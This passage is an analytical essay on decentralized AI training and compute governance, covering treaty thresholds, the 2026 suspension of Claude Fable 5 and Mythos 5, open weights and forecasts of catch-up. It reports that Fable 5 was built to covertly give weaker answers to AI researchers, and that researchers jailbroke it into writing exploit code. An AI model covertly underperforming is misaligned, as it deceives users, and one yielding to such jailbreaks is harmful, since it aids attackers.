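The treaty would also require governments to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a monitored facility within 120 days. Nvidia's B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so the eight B200s that Covenant-72B's organizers expected from each participant would exceed the limit. Splitting the hardware into smaller groups would not avoid the rule, because the treaty treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster.

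Scher and colleagues set the ban's threshold below the compute that companies already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They want a margin because nobody knows where the danger begins, and because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute each year. There is dispute over how well compute still tracks capability. Numerical caps have precedents in arms control, such as the 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

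### Why they see decentralized training as a threat

Compute governance works best when training happens in a few large, visible places. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that spreading a training run over many sites would make it harder to identify the datacenters involved. They described training on large numbers of scattered gaming GPUs as technically infeasible at the time. Pluralis did this the next year with Node0, but only for a small model.

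Scattered training would also make it harder for rival countries to check on each other. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. If many small clusters could together train a dangerous model, neither the United States nor China could be confident that the other was keeping its promises, and each would have a reason to resume the AI race.

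Shutting down a running model could also become harder. Kryś and colleagues point out that even when a company publishes a model's weights, running the model for many users still requires specialized chips, usually in datacenters that a government can reach. A network that trained and ran its own model on its members' machines might offer no such place to intervene. Alexander Long calls this the No-Off Problem. Even Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain who favours decentralization, has proposed an emergency pause on AI hardware.

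Decentralized training could also spread dangerous capabilities by letting other groups keep making open models if the companies that now publish their weights stopped doing so. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether this would be good or bad overall. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the leading ones and defences improve in the meantime. They also see a possible benefit in training on private data without its owners handing it over.

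Scher and colleagues propose a much stricter response, a treaty restricting research on distributed or decentralized methods that could let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. An international body would decide which research to monitor and which to ban. Bans would also cover funding, hosting, teaching and publishing the research. Depending on the body's decisions, the restrictions could cover much of the work of Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis, as well as Google DeepMind's work on DiLoCo.

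### What advocates concede

Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could use control of compute to infringe civil liberties, protect powerful companies from competition and entrench authoritarian rule. Monitoring could expose what people and companies do with their computers, and information that regulators collect could leak to competitors or foreign governments. Licensing could slow an industry that has grown partly because people don't need permission to use computers. They therefore recommend exempting consumer hardware, reviewing the thresholds at least once a year, letting courts review decisions, and using compute controls only against harms too large to remedy afterwards.

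Scher and colleagues accept more serious drawbacks. Their treaty would give up useful AI capabilities, end the American lead, hurt financial markets and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but defend doing so because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and they consider monitoring those computers "not morally desirable". This is a serious argument for restricting research early, but it also means the plan depends heavily on stopping ideas from spreading, and Sastry and colleagues consider ideas much harder to control than chips.

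Scher and colleagues use the decentralists' concern about concentrated power to argue for their treaty. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They think their treaty carries less risk of tyranny than letting the AI race continue. That comparison is only persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon, since anyone else would see the treaty as a new system of international surveillance to prevent a speculative danger. Scher and colleagues also say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

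Regulating AI through compute also has practical gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware, based on published research. Regulators could already use cloud companies' billing records, physical inspections and export controls. Software can also recognize AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. In tests on ten kinds of model it was right 95% of the time, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work. The American, European and British approaches have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

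The tools that a treaty would need most are the least developed. They include chips that count their own operations, records that prove how a developer trained a model, and off-switches built into hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari roughly projects that advanced chipmaking might remain concentrated enough for governments to impose these controls only until between 2032 and 2036. Progress in distributed training, among other trends, could bring that date forward. Ansari advises governments to fund research on these tools now and not to pass laws that assume they already exist.

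## The case that concentrated compute invites capture

Supporters of compute governance value chips as a target because few firms supply them and governments can deny people access to them. Decentralists think the same facts make compute dangerous. They see it as a point of capture, a resource whose controller can decide what everyone who depends on it may do. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training the most capable models takes more compute than all but a few companies and governments can buy.
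2. Those few decide how the models behave and who may use them.
3. Sooner or later a company will abuse this power or a state will seize it.
4. Ownership of models, and of the compute behind them, should therefore be spread among many people.

Alexander Long of Pluralis makes the case most fully in his 2024 paper on Protocol Learning.

### Few builders and many users

Long expects the cost of training to produce an oligopoly, with only a handful of large corporations and states able to make the best models. People who reject his remedy often share this view. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. He adds that universities can barely get access to systems built on their own research.

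Jake Brukhman of CoinFund, the Pluralis investor, hopes the trend toward concentrated compute will reverse, as it has before. Writing for Fair Observer, he recalls that IBM thought serious computing needed a mainframe until the personal computer arrived. But small machines replaced mainframes because they became good enough for most work. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the same history. Models improve with more compute, data and power, so AI systems are moving into ever larger datacenters.

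In *For the U.S. to maintain tech supremacy, it must embrace decentralization*, Brukhman (2025) cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a developer could match the leaders for a fraction of their spending. If so, compute is less of a barrier than Long thinks, which weakens the argument's starting point. But DeepSeek-V3 took about six times as much training compute as Covenant-72B, so even a cheap frontier model was well beyond what any decentralized network had managed. Brukhman also blamed the Biden administration for enriching large companies by "limiting computational power", but the administration's 2023 order required reports on very large training runs and did not cap compute.

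Long uses an AI tutor to illustrate the power to shape what models say. A student who asks for help with integration by parts gets a better answer than a textbook could give. A student who asks whether oligopolies are bad gets an opinion, and if most schools rely on a few models, millions of students get much the same one. Today's companies also keep their training data and methods secret, so outsiders can't check whether someone has deliberately or accidentally built in harmful behaviour. Long proposes publishing the whole training recipe. That would help, but it doesn't require decentralized compute, since a company with its own datacenter could publish its recipe too.

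The companies' power to choose their users became a public issue in June 2026, when Anthropic, a leading AI lab, released Claude Fable 5. The model was designed to give weaker answers, without saying so, to people it detected doing certain kinds of AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage" and that it dropped the covert limits a day after the release. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, an essay published by deeplearning.ai, objects that Anthropic still refused to let its best model help AI researchers and had only become open about refusing.

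In *One Claude to Rule Them All*, robotwave reports that the founders of Nous Research complained that the limits fell on the unusual people who "move mountains". Konwinski objected less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to decide. A researcher who gets a secretly weakened answer may also discard a good idea because the model handled it badly. Still, the backlash worked within a day, which suggests that customers and researchers have some influence over a company that has competitors.

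Prime Intellect now makes a more commercial version of the complaint. Dell Technologies Capital, one of its investors, describes a market in which a few labs could improve their own models while everyone else "rented access to models they couldn't improve". A business can solve that problem by training its own model in a rented datacenter, so the argument supports wider ownership of models but doesn't necessarily support decentralized training.

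### From company power to state power

Long argues that smaller countries can't afford frontier models of their own, so they will depend on foreign ones and have little say in how those models behave. The labs' home governments can also regulate the labs. Long thinks this may be reasonable for those countries' own citizens, but most users live elsewhere and never chose the regulators.

He also argues that competition makes companies reckless, drawing on an overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. Sastry, Scher and their colleagues also fear concentrated power but conclude that governments need better safeguards or a treaty. Long wants to give people shares in a model in proportion to the compute they contribute.

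A student essay published by Bowdoin explains the idea behind this remedy. If no company owns a model and no single server farm hosts it, "no single actor can dominantly control who accesses it". But a small group could still dominate a network by holding most of its votes, no matter who owned the machines. Long himself says that participants with more compute would have more influence and owners of large clusters could join. If a few companies own most of the world's AI chips, as the argument assumes, they could also earn the largest shares of the network's models.

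Long replies that a network with the right incentives could gather far more compute than any one company has. Then no company could buy control cheaply, and rivals would gain more from cooperating than from racing. The argument therefore depends on a prediction about how much hardware such networks can attract. Without that hardware, dividing ownership by compute would largely reproduce the concentration it was meant to fix.

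### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Eighteen months after Long's paper, the US government showed how much power it had over foreign users of an American model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same system. Mythos 5, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, went only to selected organizations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Fable 5 went on general release with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that seem dangerous.

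On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for every user. Its older models stayed online. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

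The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor and compute supplier, had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

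Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though it needed to show only that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, not that Fable 5 was harmless.

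The dispute was also hard to separate from an existing feud. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. According to Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never before applied to an American company. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports another theory, that the government was angry with Anthropic for sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company. He doubts that outsiders will ever learn the real reason.

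On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and computing power for testing them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

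*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to submit their strongest models for early government review. The executive order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that after the Fable order companies effectively needed the government's permission anyway.

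### How decentralists used the shutdown

Brukhman posted about the order the next day. According to Stephanie, in *CoinFund founder says Anthropic order proves AI control risk*, he presented the choice as one between public AI on open networks and AI under "censorship and unilateral government control". He claimed that, with new training methods, the world has enough ordinary GPUs to compete with the leading labs. A few days later he told a panel that a company is by its nature "highly susceptible to government pressure", according to The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI*.

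Illia Polosukhin, a co-founder of the blockchain NEAR, said the government had shown that it could ban any American internet product "on the whim". He wants models to answer questions on a network of encrypted machines that no one can censor. Erik Voorhees, referring to his AI app, wrote, "There's a reason we built Venice." Venice runs existing models and does not train new ones, and the same is true of much of what Polosukhin proposed. Both were advertising ways to use AI privately, which does not settle who trains it.

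Investors bought the tokens of decentralized AI projects. Bittensor's TAO rose by as much as 30% within twelve hours and about 39% over several days, then fell back, and by 18 June it was up 11% on the week. The crypto asset manager Grayscale told clients that the shutdown "drives home the need for decentralized alternatives", according to Cointelegraph's *Anthropic shutdown makes a strong case for decentralized AI* (2026). The price of TAO shows that traders expected the story to attract buyers, not that Bittensor could replace Fable 5.

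Some crypto investors thought it could not. Jesus Rodriguez, founder of the data firm Sentora, told The Defiant that the gap between decentralized models and those of the leading labs "has widened". Haseeb Qureshi of the venture firm Dragonfly expects crypto's contribution to be cheap, private access to existing open-weight models. He also worried about giving everyone the capabilities that had alarmed the government, saying, "I don't want North Korea to have Mythos."

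### What lawyers and policy analysts concluded

The Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce often uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

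The main legal question was whether Anthropic had exported anything. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks a model's weights fit this rule well. But Anthropic's users never receive the weights, only answers from the company's servers. He still considers the government's authority "plausible" because some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they help someone build tools for a cyberattack. A ban on all foreign access would then be justified only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

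Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it lets companies share a program's machine-readable code with foreigners in the United States, even though an engineer could, with great effort, reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the chance that a foreign lab will use Fable 5's answers to train a copy should not make every answer an export. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China, yet it covered every foreign national. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

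Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls the government's case "persuasive" on one of its two readings, which holds that officials who fear a leak of dangerous capabilities should stop access first and examine the technical details afterwards. But the order was badly suited to preventing such a leak. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the order did not stop an American from asking Fable 5 a question and forwarding the answer abroad. Security experts led by Alex Stamos complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*.

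Many of these critics wanted the government to follow a better procedure, and few proposed taking the power away. Transformer called the result "the worst version" of a licensing system, but accepted that truly dangerous models probably do need government oversight. Rozenshtein and Froman both want a proper legal framework. Anthropic itself supports a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process. Decentralists conclude from the same episode that nobody should have the power to shut down a model, which is a much larger claim. An arbitrary shutdown is good evidence that the United States needs clear rules and prompt court review, but it does not settle whether any government should be able to stop a model that really is dangerous.

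### Access to a model and access to chips

The government left Anthropic its chips and datacenters, and the company went on serving its other models. Officials could remove Fable 5 because one American company ran it on servers it controlled and had to obey American law. A small company offering a modest model in the same way would have been just as exposed. If Anthropic had trained Fable 5 in the largest datacenter in the world and then published its weights, the Commerce Department could not have recalled the copies.

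Concentrated compute did make the order more effective. Because few companies can train such models, one letter removed a product that had no exact substitute, and a government needs to write to only a few companies. Concentration also affects people who run models themselves. Prospect cites a finding by the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet control 85% of Canada's cloud computing. A Canadian hospital with a downloaded model may still need to rent an American company's machines to run it. That dependence is a better argument for independent hosting than for decentralized training.

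Decentralized training also had nothing comparable to offer Fable 5's users during the shutdown. Pluralis was partway through training its 8-billion-parameter model, and Covenant-72B, which was finished, was roughly as good as a Meta model from 2023. A network would need to close most of that gap before its independence could help anyone who depends on a frontier model.

### The exit that already exists

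Galaxy (2026), a crypto investment company, conceded this point in a note to clients, writing that the first protection against losing access to a closed model is open weights, "which require no crypto at all". A team can download a model such as DeepSeek or GLM and run it on its own machines. Galaxy expected services that run models for users to benefit more from the shutdown than training networks, which it considered orders of magnitude behind the frontier.

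Open models are already quite good. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, and calls them a supply that export controls "cannot reach". Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) assumes that open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a ban would only cause a short delay. Brukhman himself wrote in July that the open Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 on important benchmarks. He meant this as a challenge to Big Tech, but it also makes decentralized training look less urgent, because a company had already supplied the open model.

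Froman is less enthusiastic about the choice facing other countries. They can build on American models that Washington may withdraw, or on open models that are mostly Chinese, slightly less advanced, and carry their own risks. Open weights let users keep the model they have but do not guarantee access to the next one.

Decentralists emphasize this last weakness most. Long predicts that free releases of expensive models "will not continue". Companies that are behind publish weights to win over developers, and he thinks they will have to charge once they catch up. Brukhman cites Alibaba, which by July 2026 had released three closed models in a row.

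They are right that the sponsor decides whether to publish. But since Long made his prediction in December 2024, Chinese companies have published stronger open models than any that existed then. Sponsors have reasons to publish besides selling the model. A company may want to weaken a rival, sell computing services or attract engineers, and a government may want other countries to use its technology. Alibaba's change of course shows that one sponsor can withdraw, but users would lose open models as an alternative only if most sponsors withdrew at about the same time. Even then, users would keep the models already published, though those would gradually fall behind.

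Long's proposed replacement would also give users less freedom than open weights do. Nobody could download a Pluralis model, so users would need credentials that contributors earn during training and can pass on, much as customers now pay for access to a company's servers. The network would have to approve any changes to the model, which Long presents as a safeguard against people removing its safety features. A user who disagreed could not take a copy and leave. Galaxy sees an advantage in this design because no participant holds enough of the weights to alter or withdraw the model alone. Users would be protected from a single company's decision or a single government letter, but would still depend on the network's members to keep the model running and set its rules.

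### Other remedies for concentrated power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also says that centralization is the greatest danger in AI. In August 2026 he published a 6,500-word manifesto warning against letting one company or government have too much control. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*) that this worried him more than "any of the specific risks others are talking about". He wants to put AI "in everybody's hands" through free or affordable tools, and to auction computing power to paying users. He also opposes government reviews that delay American releases, even by a month.

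Meta promised to resume releasing open models by opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and of a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2. Axios called them the largest open models from an American company. The announcement weakens Long's forecast that free releases will end but supports his complaint that they depend on the sponsor. Zuckerberg would spread the use of AI while Meta kept the datacenters, chose which models to publish and ran the auction. Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases, but outsiders would have no vote. Zuckerberg would also benefit from rules that let large companies release models quickly.

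Konwinski worries about the same few companies, but he takes the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons more seriously and rejects "openness at all costs". He wants a research commons, an institution shared by universities, companies and the public that would have frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He cites the precedent of the internet, which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed protocols that anyone could build on. He also argues that more independent researchers would find more safety problems.

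Konwinski's commons would address the cost of training by buying compute for people who can't afford it. He accepts that it could not match the largest labs' budgets, and hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards ideas the labs have overlooked. It would also have identifiable owners, so its funders could withdraw support and a government could order it to stop. Konwinski does not treat that as a flaw, because his aim is to let more people work at the frontier. But the commons would be almost as vulnerable as Anthropic, which matters to people who want AI that no government can switch off.

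Some governments are also considering building or hosting their own models so that Washington can't cut them off, an approach supporters call AI sovereignty. Prospect expects the Fable order to encourage such projects and thinks many will start from Chinese open models. A national system would protect a country from foreign pressure but give its own government more control over what citizens can ask. Long suggests that smaller countries could instead contribute compute to a shared model and own part of it. They would avoid the expense of a national system, but each would have to accept rules in which it had only a partial say.

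## The argument that decentralized training makes compute rules futile

Supporters of compute governance expect regulators to find large training runs and, if necessary, stop them. According to the futility argument, decentralized training will prevent regulators from doing either. A run spread across many owners' machines would be hard to find, and there would be nobody in charge whom regulators could order to stop it. Developers who wanted to avoid the rules would train that way, so the rules would burden only the people who obeyed them.

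Supporters of compute rules share the argument's starting point. *What role can compute play in AI governance?*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, puts detectability first among the advantages of regulating large-scale compute. Epoch AI likewise wrote that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind the frontier. If that gap closes, supporters would have to concede much of the argument.

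### Who makes the argument

The most academic version comes from Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he rejects the label "AI" and argues that what people call AI is a set of applications running on a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. Governing it would therefore mean governing all of these, from chip sales to cloud companies to software distribution. No state has authority over the whole system, and he concludes that many proposals are infeasible, would centralize power to an extraordinary degree, or both. The Living Library's *It's just distributed computing* summarizes a later version, in which Mueller uses three case studies to argue that large-scale machine learning has existed since the rise of the internet and raised the same worries then.

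Compute governance doesn't need a clear line between AI applications and other software, which Mueller rightly says doesn't exist, because it targets very large training runs and the specialized chips they use. Mueller's objection becomes stronger as algorithms improve and dangerous training needs less hardware. If ordinary computers were ever enough for such training, a compute rule would have to cover computers in people's homes, which even Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable.

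Open-source and privacy campaigners focus more on who bears the burden of compute rules. Coin Center's objection to the Clipper chip also applies to training, because universities and startups would file reports while people with bad intentions joined networks abroad. Crypto advocates rely more on Eric Hughes's claim that nobody can shut down a widely dispersed system.

Some crypto writers add that the networks will soon be large enough to matter. TAO Daily's *Anthropic Co-Founder Highlights Covenant AI as Largest Decentralized Training Network* lists the methods that reduce traffic between machines and says that together they close the gap with the big labs "much faster than you'd expect". This confuses a shortage of bandwidth with a shortage of chips. DiLoCo's 500-fold saving is in communication, so it lets scattered chips work together but doesn't add any chips. It also makes each chip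 somewhat less productive.

### How long catching up would take

In its December 2025 study, Epoch AI put the largest decentralized runs at between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of its estimate for Grok 4. The scale of such runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest runs by big companies were growing about fivefold a year. On those figures, the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year (20 divided by 5), and the time to close it follows from a short formula:

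years to catch up = ln(gap) ÷ ln(network growth ÷ frontier growth)

A 1,000-fold gap would take ln(1,000) ÷ ln(4), or almost exactly five years, to close. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which would correspond to a starting gap of about 2,000-fold. Either way, the networks would catch up around 2031, and only if both trends held until then.

Epoch AI's estimate that 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute rests on one measurement, the 1.5-fold penalty for going from one node to eight. If each further eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5, then 10,000 nodes, about 4.4 eightfold increases from one node, would need 1.5 to the power of 4.4, or about 6, times as much. Nobody has tested this anywhere near 10,000 nodes. If the estimate is right, matching the results of a frontier run would mean closing a 6,000-fold gap in compute.

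The table shows how the answer changes with the gap and the growth rates. The smallest gap is between Covenant-72B and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

| Gap in compute | Networks 20× a year, frontier 5× | Networks 10× a year, frontier 5× | Networks 20× a year, frontier 2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 3.9 years | 7.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 1,000 | 5.0 years | 10.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 6,000 | 6.3 years | 12.6 years | 3.8 years |

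The forecast depends mostly on whether the networks keep growing 20-fold a year. If their growth slowed to tenfold a year, every catch-up time would double, whereas a gap six times as large would add only 1.3 years at the current rates.

There are reasons to doubt that decentralized training will keep growing this fast. The 600,000-fold increase starts from the very small experiments of 2020, when multiplying the scale was cheap. INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and Covenant-72B, whose report appeared about fifteen months later, took about eight times as much. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than the growth in compute for frontier models. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, and one large network could raise the rate. But Pluralis's runs later in 2026 used less compute than INTELLECT-1, and if decentralized runs were growing only as fast as those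 of the big companies, they would never catch up.

Room for growth is also limited. Epoch AI estimated from past volunteer computing and the scale of Bitcoin mining that decentralized runs could use 50 to 5,000 times more compute than they did in 2025, enough to sustain the current pace for three to six years. But the networks' compute is growing 20-fold a year, which would use up that room in 1.3 to 2.8 years. Epoch AI's range fits growth of fourfold a year, which is how fast the networks gain on the frontier, not how fast they grow. The correction strengthens its conclusion that the networks are unlikely to catch up this decade. Even at the upper limit, they would still be about 20 times behind the frontier when growth slowed, and the gap could then widen again.

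### What Covenant-72B changes

Covenant-72B was unfinished when Epoch AI published its study, so its training compute can now be recalculated. Lidin and colleagues report 1.09 trillion tokens of web text, then about 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text, for a total of about 1.1 trillion. The run's settings are consistent with that total. Each participant processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, so twenty participants would need about 139,000 steps, and the report describes step 110,000 as late in training. The usual formula therefore still gives 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. This is within the range Epoch AI had already given for the largest decentralized runs, so Grok 4 still used roughly 1,000 times as much compute.

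The same settings suggest that Epoch AI overestimated the speed of Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B. Epoch AI put it at an effective 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than Microsoft's Fairwater datacenter in Atlanta. But twenty participants taking 30 steps each would process about 236 million tokens in a round, and a round lasted about 21 minutes. That works out to about 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second, nearly 4,000 times slower than the Atlanta site.

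In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Covenant-72B, the largest decentralized run, used about 1/210 of 10^26 FLOP, so a typical Claude model of 2026 took at most about 210 times as much compute, and probably less.

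That makes the networks look much closer, but only in compute. Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model whose training took roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP by the same formula. A Claude model from 2026 can finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. A roughly hundredfold difference in compute doesn't explain all of that gap in ability, and Anthropic credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms. If that is right, a network with as much compute as Anthropic would still lack its methods, which the company mostly keeps secret.

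### When thresholds stop tracking capability

Legal compute thresholds don't rise as the leading labs use more compute, so a decentralized network could cross one long before catching up with those labs. A training run would need 21 times Covenant-72B's compute to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and 210 times to reach California's 10^26. If the compute used in decentralized runs grew 20-fold a year, it would reach the EU threshold in about one year and California's in 1.8. At the fivefold annual pace between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, it would take 1.9 and 3.3 years. European regulators could face a decentralized model above their threshold well before 2030.

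Thresholds also matter less if compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and evidence for that has been growing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than to pretrain its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Continuing the earlier trend would have taken about 10^27 FLOP and tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Researchers had also found ways to improve performance with less compute. Many in the industry told Transformer that the slowdown was temporary, so it doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering.

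Kaplan's evidence concerns a related measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a base model predicts text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on this loss, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 and scored only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, which scored 149 with a loss of 0.902.

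Compute thresholds avoid part of this problem if they count reinforcement learning, and the EU's guidelines require counting later training in general. But counting operations can't measure improvements in algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss some highly capable models, including several of Anthropic's own. Since June, the company has therefore urged governments to lower the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to cover more of Anthropic's models than of its competitors', because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than a company's usual request for rules, though a well-funded company can also comply more easily than a small one.

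Lowering the threshold helps the futility argument in one way, because it brings the line closer to what networks can reach. Regulators who lower it to keep up with efficient companies will sooner have to deal with training runs that no company controls. Both Anthropic executives also want governments or labs to look beyond compute. Kaplan recommends testing finished models, checking whether they can evade monitoring, placing outside auditors inside companies, and delaying the internal use of new models. These measures would be much easier to apply to Anthropic or OpenAI than to a network, which has no offices for an auditor to work in and no staff who could hold back a model. If regulation relied on them, decentralized projects would be even harder to cover than under a compute threshold.

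### What an avoidable rule still does

A compute rule may still make dangerous training slower, smaller and more expensive even if some developers can avoid it. The comparison with encryption is misleading because a copy of PGP cost almost nothing and worked as well as the original. A developer who avoids the rule by training over the internet gets a worse model for the same money, or has to buy more chips to make up the difference.

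By a rough estimate, a developer whose compute grows fivefold a year would make up for the sixfold penalty in about 1.1 years. A developer with a fixed number of chips would have to wait for better algorithms, which would take about 1.6 years on Scher and colleagues' figure that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. These delays are short compared with the lifetime of a law, but long in a field where a year-old model can already be out of date.

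In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rahman (2026) argues that developers could arrange their hardware to escape registration and monitoring. Rahman therefore argues that regulators need ways to catch them, such as whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and memory and compute thresholds for clusters.

Kryś and colleagues deny that low-communication training makes compute unimportant, because it changes how developers can arrange their chips but doesn't reduce the number they need. A large company can also copy any method that helps decentralized networks and apply it to far more hardware. They expect export controls on chips to remain useful, and suggest extending them to the networking equipment inside each machine and to fast memory, which can account for nearly half the cost of the most advanced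 chips. Regulators can control sales even if they can't detect training runs.

Decentralized runs can also be visible to governments. Covenant AI recruited strangers through a public blockchain, and anyone with suitable machines could join without approval, including a government official. A group that wanted secrecy would have to vet its members, which would make it harder to gather hardware. A large permissionless network is unlikely to train a model without anyone noticing, though its openness doesn't give a government the power to stop the run.

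Most of the developers that the rules target also have little reason to switch to decentralized training. Epoch AI thinks frontier companies are unlikely to train over the public internet, since they can afford more efficient datacenters. These companies have customers, shareholders and offices, and one that hid a training run would struggle to sell the resulting model. Even if a threshold binds only these companies, it covers the developers with the most capable models.

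The claim that compute rules burden only the compliant is therefore weakest against existing laws. The EU's systemic-risk threshold and California's are both far above Covenant-72B's compute, so neither affects a university or a volunteer group. The claim is much stronger against the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, because Covenant-72B used nearly 50 times the compute of the treaty's lower limit. The treaty would place a real burden on a law-abiding research group, while a network of people in uncooperative countries might carry on.

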